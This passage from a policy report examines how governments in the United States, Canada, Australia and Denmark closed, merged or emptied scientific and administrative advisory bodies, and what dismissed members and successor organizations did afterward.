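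Many of the department's closures were closer to mergers. Forty-nine of the 75 committees were at NIH, and most of these reviewed grant applications. NIH's institutes had run the first round of review for about 22 percent of grants, and NIH moved that work to its central review office. It expected to save more than $65 million a year and reduce bias, according to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (2025). NIH (2026) describes new standing panels at that office for training grants and other special applications.

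The committees' work therefore continued, though perhaps less well. Christoph Buettner, who chaired one of the old committees and now leads a new panel, told Bloomberg Government that NIH had lost decades of accumulated expertise in the change. In the same article, Bloomberg Government reported that the 1972 act does not cover the new panels. That may not be true of all of them, because Public Citizen lists a special emphasis panel at the central office among the remaining chartered committees.

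In August 2025, the Department of Energy closed six committees, each covering a field such as high-energy physics or scientific computing, and replaced them with a single committee. The new committee first met at the end of March 2026, so the department went about seven months without a meeting of either the old committees or the new one. Juan Meza, a mathematician who had served on the computing committee, doubts that one group can know enough about every field. NASA closed six of its eleven committees and calls the change a restructuring, but in March 2026 it also began winding down the science committee directly above five of them.

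Public Citizen marks another 28 of the health department's 273 committees as administratively inactive, meaning they exist mainly on paper. One of them advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on communicating risks. The agency wants to end it but needs Congress's approval. The department closed 27 percent of its committees in 2025, or about 31 percent if the inactive ones are excluded.

Committees that survived often met less. The department's committees held 91 open meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. The FDA's committees met on 15 days, down from 41 in 2024, while the agency began convening "expert panels" outside the act. At one of these, on hormone therapy for menopause, the public could not testify and the panelists' conflicts of interest were not recorded.

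By mid-2026, just over 750 committees remained across the government, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. That suggests a loss of well over 160, but the database was slow to record closures, and groups may treat inactive committees differently.

| Wave | Committees before | Committees after | Problem with the comparison | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1977–1978 | 1,159 at the start of 1977 | 816 at the end of 1978 | Includes many mergers | Carter |
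| Clinton, 1993–1996 | 1,305, of which 833 discretionary | 1,000, of which 530 discretionary | Membership and meetings rose | Stevens |
| Trump, 2019 | 1,019 in fiscal 2017 | Nearly 960 in fiscal 2019 | Later figure may include committees that closed that year | Congressional Research Service; GAO |
| Trump, 2025–2026 | About 1,000 in January 2025 | More than 750 in mid-2026 | Incomplete records; many NIH panels merged | Public Citizen; Union of Concerned Scientists |

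### Removing the members

A statute can require a committee to exist without protecting its members from removal. An administration that cannot abolish a committee, or prefers to keep it, can dismiss the members instead, as Nixon in effect did with his science advisory committee in 1973.

Administrations of both parties have changed who advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants created a conflict of interest. Critics replied that the rule excluded many university researchers but left scientists with industry funding eligible. In February 2020 a federal court in New York struck the rule down in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* because the agency had not adequately explained why it was abandoning its earlier practice. A federal appeals court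 in Washington found a similar fault that April.

In March 2021 Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the agency's Science Advisory Board and its clean-air committee. He argued that the previous administration had compromised the way members were chosen, and invited those he dismissed to reapply. Trump's second administration fired the whole Science Advisory Board in early 2025 and did not name successors until April 2026. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the new board has 11 fewer members, and several come from the chemical industry. The two dismissals had different stated aims, but Regan's made it harder for Democrats to argue that a new administration should never dismiss a whole board.

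The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees on Trump's first day back in office. The committees included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies, and a board on AI safety and security set up in 2024. By autumn 2025 the department had formally ended three committees and left about a dozen without members. It refilled its general advisory council, whose new members included Rudy Giuliani and the radio host Mark Levin. It also reappointed the investor Marc Andreessen, whom it had earlier dismissed from the council.

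In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Kennedy said conflicts of interest had made the committee a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. Medical organizations objected that several of his replacements had a record of promoting doubts about vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the new appointments, ruling that they probably violated the act's balance requirement. Kennedy's department later rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and put more emphasis on vaccine risks.

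In April 2026 the White House fired the National Science Board, which oversees and advises the National Science Foundation. Scientific American reports 22 dismissals and the Union of Concerned Scientists 25, perhaps because the higher figure includes every seat. A White House spokesperson said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Arthrex*, raised constitutional questions about a board whose members the Senate had not confirmed, and that the administration wanted Congress to update the law. A constitutional problem would be a good reason to change how members are appointed, but a weaker one for emptying the board before Congress has acted. By mid-2026 no replacement had been reported.

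Courts have so far done more to limit how an administration chooses advisers than to stop it dismissing them. The vaccine ruling concerned whether the new members were balanced, and the 2020 rulings concerned an unexplained restriction on who could serve. In January 2026 a judge ruled against the Department of Energy for having five hand-picked researchers write a climate report in private, outside the act's procedures. In 2025, by contrast, the Supreme Court held that the health secretary may remove members of the US Preventive Services Task Force and override its recommendations on screening tests and preventive drugs. The task force kept its members into 2026, but it has not met since March 2025.

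An administration can also empty a committee by letting its members' terms run out. The last terms on EPA's children's health committee expired in February 2026. The agency had promised new members by March 1, but months later it had appointed none.

### What dismissed members did next

The Commerce Department ended the Census Bureau's scientific advisory committee in March 2025 but did not publish the formal notice until June (The Census Project, *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees*, 2025). Former members then set up an independent version of the committee and published consensus recommendations.

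Kennedy appointed 21 new members to the federal autism committee, at least eight of whom supported the disproven theory that vaccines cause autism. In March 2026 autism researchers and advocates formed an independent rival group. They planned its first meeting for March 19, the same day as the federal committee's meeting. The health department then cancelled the federal meeting without giving a reason.

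The Union of Concerned Scientists is helping former members of EPA's clean-air and children's health committees form similar groups. In its toolkit for independent committees, it advises them to follow many of the act's rules voluntarily by announcing meetings early, keeping minutes and disclosing conflicts of interest. It also suggests sending recommendations to the public dockets where agencies collect comments on proposed rules. Using the dockets is a sensible way to get advice on the record, but the organization campaigns against the administration's science policies, and officials who distrust it can easily dismiss the panels it supports.

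Independent panels also lose the staff time and access to officials that an agency provided. Federal staff time cost about $75,000 per committee in 1996, half of the average committee's total cost. Agency officials came to meetings to present their plans and answer questions, but they have no duty to do this for an outside group. It is too early to know how much influence the new panels will have.

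Dismissed committee members usually lose much less income than dismissed employees, such as the Office of Technology Assessment's analysts, because most are volunteers with a main job elsewhere. Some committees pay a small stipend, typically $200 for each day of meetings, and others cover only travel. Their outside income also explains how dismissed members could form new panels so quickly, since they did not need to raise money for salaries first.

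Members can still lose a role that matters to them. Netia McCray, who has had long COVID since early in the pandemic, joined the federal committee on the disease in 2025 to speak for other patients. The administration ended the committee before its first meeting. McCray's job running an education nonprofit did not depend on the committee, but few other positions would have given a patient a formal say in federal research.

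The greater harm may be to people who relied on the advice. The CDC's committee on hospital infections made 540 recommendations over more than three decades, and the agency adopted 90 percent of them in its guidelines. When the government closed the committee in March 2025, its members were working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads between patients. Hilary Babcock, a committee member, told Michigan Public that the CDC has interim guidance on the fungus but is no longer updating it.

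## Canada's science councils and national science advisors

Since 1992 Canadian governments have closed two science-advice bodies that had their own acts of Parliament, the Science Council of Canada and the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, as well as the office of the national science advisor, which had no act. A Canadian prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually count on Parliament to repeal an advisory body's act, whereas a US president needs Congress to abolish a committee that a statute requires.

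### The Science Council's rise and decline

Parliament created the Science Council in 1966, after a royal commission found the existing system for advising the cabinet on science "virtually inoperative". *Canadian Science Policy and the Retreat from Transformative Politics* (Clowater, 2012) traces its history. The council began with 25 members, some of them senior civil servants, and a budget of $0.8 million (this and all amounts below are in Canadian dollars). Later it had up to 30 members, all from outside government, and only the chair drew a salary. In 1968 it became a crown corporation, a state-owned body that controls its own budget. Ministers could request studies, but in practice the council chose its own topics, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Science Council of Canada*. It released its official reports to the public and the cabinet at the same time.

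The council recommended policies to the government, unlike the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment. Its most disputed report, *Forging the Links* (1979), argued that foreign ownership had kept Canada from developing the economy of an industrialized country. It urged the government to favor Canadian-owned firms in purchasing, grants and taxes, and to help merge some manufacturers into large "core companies". The economist Kristian Palda replied that industrial policy was not specifically part of the council's mandate and that foreign-owned firms spent more on research than Canadian ones. He also accused the council of lobbying for jobs for scientists and engineers.

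Brian Mulroney's Conservatives won the 1984 election and ordered a review of 989 government programs. The team that examined the Science Council of Canada had no members with a background in science or technology, and reviewers spent an average of less than three person-days on each program. The team did not recommend a cut, but in 1985 the government halved the council's $5 million budget. More than a dozen council members went to the prime minister's office to protest but did not get a meeting. At a press conference, the council's representatives called the cuts "punitive and draconian". The science minister, Tom Siddon, refused to reverse them but promised that the council would remain independent.

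After losing half its funding, the council largely gave up long studies and issued short statements based on workshops. In 1987 the government set up the National Advisory Board on Science and Technology, whose members came mostly from the private sector and advised the prime minister privately. The council thought the two bodies would complement each other, since it worked in public and on longer-term questions. But with the board in place, the government could close the council and still have scientific advice.

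### The 1992 budget

On February 25, 1992, the finance minister announced in the budget speech that the government would "eliminate, consolidate, defer or privatize" 46 public bodies. Dufour and Kinder quote the speech in *Canada requires a new, effective and inclusive science advisory architecture*. It named four bodies to be eliminated: the Science Council, the Economic Council, the Law Reform Commission and the Canadian Institute for International Peace and Security. Clowater writes that the government cut all 46 bodies, but the speech's wording shows that it planned to merge, privatize or postpone some of them. The package saved $22 million.

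Many people suspected that the government was punishing its critics. Charlene Catterall, a Liberal member of Parliament, said it was "very good at getting rid of its critics". Other observers thought the council had "died a natural death" because it had too little access to people in power. Clowater puts more weight on a disagreement over economic policy, in which the council still wanted the state to direct industrial development while the government had embraced free trade and the market.

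These explanations are compatible, but the timing favors the second and third. The council had been most combative before 1985. By 1992 it was working on links between universities and industry, a subject the government also liked, so a government that wanted to silence it had less reason to than in 1985. The earlier budget cut also seems to have made closure easier, since this time nobody marched to the prime minister's office.

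The Science Council of Canada closed in June 1992. Its report *Reaching for Tomorrow* (1992) was in production when the budget came out, and the council published it that month with a notice of its own abolition. The report was meant to be the first in an annual series on Canadian science policy. The University of Ottawa keeps a copy online.

An act to dissolve certain corporations and other bodies probably ended the Science Council formally in March 1993, about nine months after its staff had left. Department of Justice Canada's *Table of Public Statutes and Responsible Ministers* (2006) shows that the act came into force in stages that month. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Economic Council of Canada* also gives 1993 as the year of the Economic Council's dissolution.

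Little public information exists about what happened to the staff. Judith Maxwell, who headed the Economic Council when it closed, later founded a think tank, Canadian Policy Research Networks.

### Arthur Carty's small office

Later in the 1990s the government replaced the private advisory board with another council, which would no longer write its own reports, according to *Federal policies create crisis in university research funding*, an article from the Canadian Association of University Teachers. In 2004 Prime Minister Paul Martin added a national science advisor, Arthur Carty, a chemist who had led the National Research Council for ten years. Carty called the post the first of its kind, but Roger Voyer complained in the science-policy newsletter Research Money that people had forgotten earlier advisors. The newsletter's *Government closes Office of the National Science Advisor* called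 Carty the first advisor since 1971.

In March 2008, Carty described the office's problems to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology (*Evidence*, 2008). He had been the office's only permanent employee until an executive assistant joined him in 2006, so its other staff must have been temporary or on loan. Its budget was about $815,000 in its last full fiscal year. Carty said his British counterpart had a staff of 120 and his American counterpart 60.

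Carty's limited access to the prime minister and the cabinet was a problem from the start. He had no job description and no regular meetings with them, though Martin sometimes phoned him at weekends, once about an article in the journal Science that criticized a Canadian research funder. One MP read out an article from Research Money reporting that Carty had asked Martin in 2005 for a stronger mandate and had not received one.

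Within months of taking office in early 2006, Stephen Harper's Conservative government moved the advisor from the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, to Industry Canada. Calamai's *A science job for the options czar* describes the move as part of a wider clear-out by Kevin Lynch, the new head of the civil service. Carty saw one possible advantage, because a minister, unlike an advisor, can take proposals to the cabinet. But the industry minister restricted the office to three areas of work. Carty had little say in the government's 2007 science strategy, and Harper never asked for his advice.

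In October 2007 Carty learned that the office would close early the next year. According to an opposition MP, Harper told the House of Commons that Carty had voluntarily retired. Carty told the committee that he announced his retirement only after learning of the closure. Both statements may be literally true, but a list of departures that recorded only "retired" would omit the reason he left.

### A council in place of an advisor

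The government said it closed the national science advisor's office because a new Science, Technology and Innovation Council would do much of the advisor's work. Conservative MPs argued that Carty's office had suffered from a vague mandate, whereas the 18-member council had a clear one and would regularly publish comparisons of Canada's scientific performance with other countries'. James Rajotte, the committee's Conservative chair, said the council's head, Howard Alper, was "in essence" the new science advisor.

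Some MPs also attacked Carty's expenses. Travel and hospitality had averaged about $100,000 a year, around an eighth of the budget, a share that looked large partly because the office had few salaries to pay. Carty answered that the industry minister had made him an international ambassador for Canadian science, and that this required travel. One MP asked about an 87-cent coffee. Another item, $3,000 for an evening at the opera, dated from before Carty took the job.

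Carty argued that Canada needed both the new council and a national science advisor, as in Britain and the United States, because a council of part-time members could not answer a prime minister's urgent questions about a disease outbreak. He also doubted the council's independence, since three members were deputy ministers and much of its advice would be confidential. This second objection was weaker because, as an MP pointed out, Carty was a public servant too, and his own advice to Martin had been mostly informal and private.

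Michèle Demers, who led a union representing 55,000 government scientists and other professionals, called the closure "deeply disturbing", according to Physics Today's *Canada abolishes science adviser post*. Pekka Sinervo, a physicist at the University of Toronto, also regretted it, but added that the government had used so little of Carty's advice that nobody could tell whether the post would have worked.

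Carty left the public service at the end of March 2008. Paul Dufour, the office's interim executive director, later became a senior fellow at the University of Ottawa's Institute for Science, Society and Policy, and now writes about how to replace the advisory bodies that Ottawa closed. He is probably also the Paul Dufour who co-wrote a Science Council study in 1980, which would mean he worked for two of those bodies.

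The office's most durable product was the Council of Canadian Academies, a separate organization that assembles experts to assess the evidence on policy questions. Carty had pressed the government to fund its creation. The council started with a $30 million endowment, so it did not depend on winning a new appropriation each year. Its newsletter, *The Advance* (2026), was advertising a series of online discussions about AI in November 2026.

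Around 2011, Quebec closed the science council that had advised it for more than three decades. The province now has a chief scientist, Rémi Quirion. Dufour called the stated reason for the closure, saving money, "risible" for such a small organization, but noted that the council's reports remain available in an archive.

### The Round Table and the fight over its archive

Mulroney's government set up the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy in 1988 to advise on combining environmental protection with economic growth. Parliament gave it its own act in 1993. Several of its reports concluded that Canada would miss its 2020 target for greenhouse gas emissions unless the federal government did more.

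Harper's government announced the Round Table's closure in the 2012 budget. John Baird, a minister in that government, objected that the Round Table kept promoting a carbon tax that voters had rejected. WordDisk's *National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy* quotes him as saying, "It should agree with Canadians. It should agree with the government." Unlike OTA's leading opponents, who mostly called it redundant, Baird openly gave disagreement with the government as a reason for closure.

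Some conservatives defended the Round Table. The website of Elizabeth May MP (2012), the Green Party leader, collected objections from Round Table members and from Bob Mills, a former Conservative MP. The government still closed the Round Table, but let it operate until the end of March 2013. In that time it published reports it had already planned, including one on how Canada could prosper in a low-carbon economy (National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, 2012). Its president, David McLaughlin, left when his five-year term ended in August 2012, and the board had to find an interim replacement, according to Democracy Astray's *We were kind of last man standing* (2012), which reposts a newspaper article.

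The Round Table planned to give its research and website to Sustainable Prosperity, a research network at the University of Ottawa. On March 26, 2013, five days before the closure, the environment minister, Peter Kent, forbade the transfer. Kent also barred the Round Table from adding anything to its website, so it could not post its final report, a collection of reflections by its past leaders. Somebody leaked the report to a news site, which published it in full, as The Narwhal's *Leaked National Roundtable Environment and Economy's Final Farewell Report* describes.

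Kent said the environment department would take over the material and keep it public. But Pembina Institute's *Farewell to National Round Table on Environment and Economy* reported that the research had already disappeared from the Round Table's website, and directed readers to an unofficial archive. A version of the original site was online again in January 2025, but for a time the work's survival depended on outsiders who had made copies. OTA's closing team had avoided this problem by giving copies to many institutions.

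### Why an act of Parliament gave weak protection

Canada's prime minister normally leads the largest party in the House of Commons, and that party's MPs nearly always vote with the government. A majority government that wants to close an advisory body can therefore also repeal its act. Reviving the Round Table would take a new act because it lost both its funding and its act, whereas OTA lost only its funding.

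The government can make repeal easier still by putting it in a budget bill. The Round Table's repeal was division 40 of part 4 of Bill C-38, which implemented the 2012 budget, according to openParliament's *Evidence of meeting #62 for Finance*. MPs could discuss the division in committee, but at the final vote they had to accept or reject the whole bill. Budget votes are also confidence votes, and a government that loses one normally has to resign or call an election. A Conservative MP who wanted to save the Round Table would therefore have had to risk bringing down the government. The bill became law on June 29, 2012, and the repeal took effect on April 1, 2013, according to the Government of Canada's *Repealed Statutes*.

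The Senate, Parliament's appointed upper house, occasionally blocks the government's plans. After the 1992 budget, Mulroney's government also tried to merge a research funder, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, with the Canada Council, which funds the arts. Keefer complained that the government had consulted neither scholars nor artists. The Senate defeated the bill in 1993, and the two funders remain separate. But such defeats are rare, and this one saved a research funder, which had grant holders to defend it.

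A statute might have helped Carty more than it helped the Round Table. Harper had only a minority of seats in 2008, so opposition MPs could call a hearing on the closure. They could not stop it, because the office existed by executive decision and the government could close it without a vote. If an act had established the post, Harper would have needed support from at least one other party to repeal it, though the government could still have moved the office and ignored its advice. By 2012 Harper had a majority, so the Round Table's act did little more than require the government to repeal it in public.

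### What was missing between 2008 and 2017

After Carty left, the new council advised ministers, the Council of Canadian Academies published assessments, and departments still had their own scientists. But the government lacked a full-time advisor who could quickly answer the prime minister's questions about problems that crossed several departments.

Carty had also held separate meetings for the heads of the research funders and the deputy ministers of science-based departments to discuss shared problems. He had represented Canada at twice-yearly meetings of G8 science ministers and advisors, and his office had built up a technology foresight program, which looked for distant opportunities and risks. Other officials may have taken over parts of this work, but one person was no longer responsible for all of it.

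Since 1992, Canada had also lacked a federal body that chose its own topics across all of science and published recommendations on them. The Round Table did something similar for the environment and the economy until 2013. The Council of Canadian Academies came closest after that, but its task is to assess evidence, not to propose policy as the Science Council did.

It is hard to say how much the closure of Carty's office worsened decisions. He had been marginal since 2006, so the government had stopped using much of what the office offered well before it closed.

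### The chief science advisor since 2017

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government restored the role in September 2017 under a new title, chief science advisor, and appointed Mona Nemer, a molecular cardiologist who had been vice-president for research at the University of Ottawa. She was to give impartial advice to the prime minister and the science minister, according to the Council of Canadian Academies. She was also to recommend ways to make government science available to the public and to let federal scientists speak freely about their work. This last duty responded to complaints that Harper's government had muzzled them.

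Nemer advised the government during the COVID-19 pandemic and led work on a model scientific integrity policy and an open science plan, according to McGill University's *Four burning questions for Canada's Chief Science Advisor Mona Nemer*. She also has a youth council of early-career scientists. Her job has lasted more than twice as long as Carty's, but through a series of short terms. When her first term expired, apparently in September 2020, officials would not say whether she still held the post, according to The Logic's *Federal chief science advisor's term expires, Ottawa mum on renewal*. Lowey's *Increasing the place of science within government* (2024) reports that the government renewed her term that year and again in 2022 and 2024. Her current term runs for three years from September 25, 2024.

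The post still has no act of its own. In 2022 the House of Commons science committee recommended legislation to make it permanent, and Nemer reminded the committee of this on June 8, 2026 (Nemer 2026, *Science Advice*). Until Parliament passes such a law, a government could end the post, as Harper's government ended Carty's, or let a term expire.

Her answers that day, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026), suggest that access is again the more immediate problem. She had not met the prime minister one-on-one since the election of April 2025, though she had met his chief of staff and several ministers and expected to see him within weeks. Nemer told the committee that "there is no obligation to be consulted," and nobody had consulted her about cuts to science across government departments or a proposed change to the pesticide law. The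 agriculture department had not asked her about its decision to close seven research sites. One MP said that 364 of the department's 665 planned layoffs were in its science branch.

Nemer was less marginal than Carty had been at the end. The government had consulted her on its AI strategy, and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had just asked her how to turn more Canadian research into products. In recent weeks she had also advised the government to prepare a nuclear fusion strategy. Nemer said she saw no lack of interest in science, and pointed to the $1.7 billion the government had committed to recruiting leading researchers. But an advisor who hears mainly about new projects, not cuts, has little chance to warn the government before it closes a laboratory.

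An act that only made the post permanent would not change this. It could do more by requiring departments to consult the advisor before closing research facilities, or by requiring ministers to respond publicly to her advice. A majority government could repeal those requirements, but only openly, whereas today it can leave her out of a decision without anyone noticing until an MP asks.

The federal government is also planning a new council for science, technology and innovation, which Nemer hopes will help draw up a national strategy. If the council is created, Canada will have the combination of advisor and council that Carty recommended in 2008. Nemer was still in office in September 2026, when the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *SMP 2026 Delegates Selected* (2026) named her as a partner in a program that brings scientists to Parliament. Her term ends in September 2027.

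## Three closures with different endings: Australia, Denmark and the Administrative Conference

A majority government in Canada can close an advisory body, even one established by its own act of parliament. An act can offer more protection in Australia, where voters elect the Senate and the government often lacks a majority in it. In September 2013 Tony Abbott's new conservative government moved to close two climate-advice bodies, one with an act and one without.

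### The Climate Commission and the Climate Change Authority

A Labor government set up the Climate Commission in February 2011 to explain climate change to the public. The commission had no act of parliament behind it, so Abbott's government could close it immediately. On September 19, 2013, the government's second day in office, the environment minister, Greg Hunt, told the commission's head, the scientist Tim Flannery, that it was closing. *Climate Commission abolished by Abbott* (Davis, 2013) reported the news the same day. Abbott said the closure was to save money, but it also kept an election promise, according to a Science news story reprinted in *Is the Abbott Government Marching to the Beat of the Tea Party's Drum?* (2013). The government also merged the separate climate change department into the environment department.

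The Climate Change Authority gives the government expert advice on reducing emissions. Parliament created it by an act in 2011, so Abbott needed both chambers to abolish it. Labor and the Greens voted down his bill in the Senate on March 3, 2014, as The New Daily's *Abbott stifled as senate blocks bill to scrap climate authority* (2014) reported. The vote was 38 to 32, according to RegFollower. A month earlier, under threat of abolition, the Authority had still given the government unwelcome advice, recommending that Australia triple its target for cutting emissions.

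The government's second bill to abolish the Authority never passed. In July 2014 a new Senate repealed the price on carbon emissions but left the Authority in place. The government needed the votes of senators from the party of Clive Palmer, a mining businessman who had publicly opposed abolition.

The Authority was much weaker afterward. It lost much of its staff, and its chair, the former central bank governor Bernie Fraser, resigned in September 2015. The economist John Quiggin left in 2017 in protest at the government's refusal to accept the Authority's advice. The Authority recovered after Labor returned to power in 2022 and passed a law that requires the minister to seek its advice on emissions targets. Because it still existed, Labor could rebuild it instead of founding a new body.

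The two bodies had the same creators, subject and opponent, so their different fates are good evidence that an act can protect an advisory body. But the Authority also had duties that the commission lacked. Several other laws relied on it for periodic reviews of climate measures, and the government had to amend those laws too. It planned to give the reviews to the minister, according to the summary of Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]*. The abolition bill was also one of eleven that would together have dismantled the carbon price. Labor and the Greens were defending that whole policy, and might not have fought as hard for a body that informed the public.

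The act protected the Authority only because Abbott lacked a Senate majority. With a majority, he could probably have abolished it within months, much as Canada's government did with the Round Table on the environment.

### How donors paid for the Climate Council

The former commissioners set up a nonprofit, the Climate Council, to continue their work. It began accepting donations on September 23, four days after the closure. By the end of the next day, 7,200 people had given A$218,000, according to the encyclopedia article *Climate Council*. Within about a week the total was close to A$1 million. *Climate Council raises $1m through its fundraising drive in Australia* (Brittlebank, 2013) reports that the council's chief executive, Amanda McKenzie, said 20,000 people had given an average of A$50 each.

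The commission had received A$1.6 million a year from the government, according to SBS's *Climate Council nets $1m in donations*, so the first appeal raised enough to replace about seven months of that funding. Crikey, an Australian news site, doubted that donations would continue once the initial enthusiasm faded. The council had to compete with established environmental groups such as the Australian Conservation Foundation, which had an income of A$12.7 million in 2011–12. The University of Melbourne had considered taking the body in, which might have made it more stable.

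Donations continued, and by the 2018–19 financial year the council had more than 4,800 regular donors, who gave an average of A$28 at a time. If all of them gave monthly, these gifts alone would have brought in about A$1.6 million a year, the same as the commission's old budget before adjusting for inflation. Some gave weekly, so the total was probably higher.

This was possible partly because the commission's main audience was the public, who could pay for the work directly. Flannery was also well known, his dismissal was national news, and the budget to replace was small. The Climate Change Authority would have had much more difficulty, because donors could have paid its analysts but could not have given a charity the official job of reviewing the government's climate laws.

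Donor funding also changed the council's relationship with the government. The council asked donors not to try to influence its work, which may have protected its research. But many donors were presumably angry at what Abbott had done, and ministers could easily see the council as part of the opposition. In Chemistry World's *Climate Council will continue to provide independent advice after raising A$1 million*, the climate scientist Will Steffen said the level of support would "send a strong message to government". That is a good reason to donate to a public campaign, but it would not encourage a minister to ask for the council's advice.

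### The Danish Board of Technology becomes a foundation

The Danish Board of Technology also continued outside government, but mostly by selling its services. The Danish parliament set up a temporary board in 1986 and replaced it with a new one under an act of June 1995, a few months before Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The board advised parliament, as OTA did, but was also supposed to inform public debate. It became known for methods that involved ordinary citizens.

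In November 2011 a centre-left government, in office since the previous month, planned to close the board as part of the 2012 budget. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, prepared a bill to repeal its act. On November 18 the heads of Europe's other parliamentary technology-assessment offices sent the Danish parliament an open letter through their network, EPTA, saying they were "very surprised" and warning that closure could cut Denmark off from their joint work (EPTA, 2011). The chairwoman of the responsible committee in Germany's parliament sent a letter with much of the same wording (German Bundestag, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*, 2011). The letters are good evidence of the board's reputation abroad, but their senders had no vote in the Danish parliament.

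The Danish parliament's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* repealed the Board of Technology's act and transferred the board's assets and liabilities to the research ministry. On June 20, 2012, a new nonprofit foundation with almost the same name took over the board's operations. Lars Klüver, the old board's director, stayed on to run the foundation.

The foundation had to earn its income from paid projects. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, which describes the foundation as of March 2013, gives its expected turnover as about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year. The foundation could build on the old board's paid work for Danish municipalities, regions and government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament. OTA had no other paying customers when Congress stopped funding it.

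The change affected how the organization chose its topics. A public grant had let the old board study questions it considered important, whereas the foundation planned meetings to find projects, partners and money together. It could still hold hearings for parliamentary committees, answer members' questions and send them short briefings, but somebody now had to pay for this work. To protect its independence, the foundation promised rules to limit clients' influence on projects, and separate companies for some kinds of business. Such rules can stop a client from changing a study's findings, but they don't help when a question matters to parliament and no client wants an answer.

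The foundation also lost its legal duty to advise parliament, and in 2013 the two were still working out a new relationship. Parliament's science committee was expected to choose two members of the foundation's board of representatives, and an evaluation that year was meant to help settle the longer-term arrangement.

EPTA's account, which the Danes probably supplied, links the closure to a decade of "block politics". As left and right parties cooperated less, they had less use for independent assessments, and requests for parliamentary hearings fell sharply in the last five years. This is plausible, and it resembles Peter Blair's view that OTA had too few supporters among ordinary members. But the board had an obvious reason to attribute its closure to changes in parliament rather than to its own work becoming less useful.

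With less demand from parliament, the foundation looked for work elsewhere. It planned to advise more local and international decision-makers and to apply its methods to problems less related to technology. It had already organized citizen consultations on global warming and biodiversity in many countries. The Danish Board of Technology's *Partners* page lists both the Danish and European parliaments, but doesn't show how much work the foundation does for either.

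### How the Administrative Conference closed

Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) in 1995, and it had no donors or clients to keep it going. It had no staff for more than fourteen years, but it came back as the same agency under the same act.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) studies how federal agencies make rules, decide cases and deal with the public, and recommends improvements. Its subject is closer to law than to science. A small staff hires outside scholars to write reports, and the members debate the recommendations. Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) lists the members as a chairman, ten presidential appointees, 50 senior federal officials and 40 outside experts. Only the chairman is paid. ACUS issued about 200 recommendations between 1968 and 1995, and the government carried out more than two-thirds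 of them at least in part.

*An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (Jensen, 2015) gives the fullest account of the Conference's closure and return. Jensen worked on the revival as a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, so her account is well informed but sympathetic.

The spending fight resembled OTA's, with the chambers reversed. The House bill gave ACUS no money to operate. The Senate voted to give it $1.8 million, but the final law provided only $600,000 to shut it down. Even Richard Shelby, the senator who proposed the rescue, had told a reporter that summer that people considered the agency "basically a waste of money". ACUS stopped work on October 31, 1995, a month after OTA (Pritzker, 2015, *Administrative Conference of the United States Historical Supplement*).

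Jensen finds no definitive reason for the closure. Few members of Congress knew what ACUS did, Republicans wanted to shrink the government, and the agency had no champion among the Senate's Republican leaders. It had also angered administrative law judges, the officials who decide cases inside agencies, by recommending periodic reviews of their performance.

ACUS's shutdown was less orderly than OTA's. Its research director, Jeffrey Lubbers, recalled that the archives were "distributed rather hurriedly" and the staff were laid off without ceremony. A new commission on bankruptcy law got some of the computers.

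### The people who brought it back

Most ACUS members kept their main jobs when it closed. They were government lawyers, judges, professors and private attorneys who had served without pay, so the closure did not force them out of the field. Several also had much more influence than a typical laid-off analyst. Antonin Scalia, who had chaired ACUS in the early 1970s, and Stephen Breyer, who had taken part in its work from 1981 to 1994, were both Supreme Court justices by 1995.

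Lubbers provided much of the continuity after ACUS closed. He had worked there for twenty years and joined American University's law faculty in 1996, according to his 2010 testimony, *Statement of Jeffrey S. Lubbers*. He published articles calling for the agency's return, advised congressional staff at length and testified at hearings. The American Bar Association lobbied for funding year after year. It also took over the agency's guide to administrative procedure laws, which House Judiciary Committee staff had continued to use. Members of Congress kept introducing bills that would have given the defunct agency new duties.

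The campaign gained a sponsor in Congress in 2003, when Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican, became chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for the agency's statute. Cannon had worked on regulation at the Interior Department, and his brother had been a member of ACUS. He made reviving the agency a priority and recruited Democrats as well as Republicans. In May 2004 Justices Scalia and Breyer testified together in its favor. Their very different views made them valuable witnesses for an agency that needed to look nonpartisan.

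Cannon introduced a bill that July to authorize new funding, and President George W. Bush signed it in October. The law allowed Congress to spend $3 million on ACUS in the first year, but ACUS did not get the money for more than four years. Some House members and staff thought the White House budget office already did ACUS's work, so Cannon's subcommittee asked the Congressional Research Service for a memo comparing the two and gave it to the doubters.

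The subcommittee also ran a large study of administrative law, partly to remind colleagues what ACUS had done. One part, on how agencies used science advisory committees, failed because several agencies were reluctant to take part, even after the subcommittee's leaders from both parties asked them to. Jensen treats this as evidence that ACUS was needed, since its members included senior agency officials who could persuade their colleagues to cooperate.

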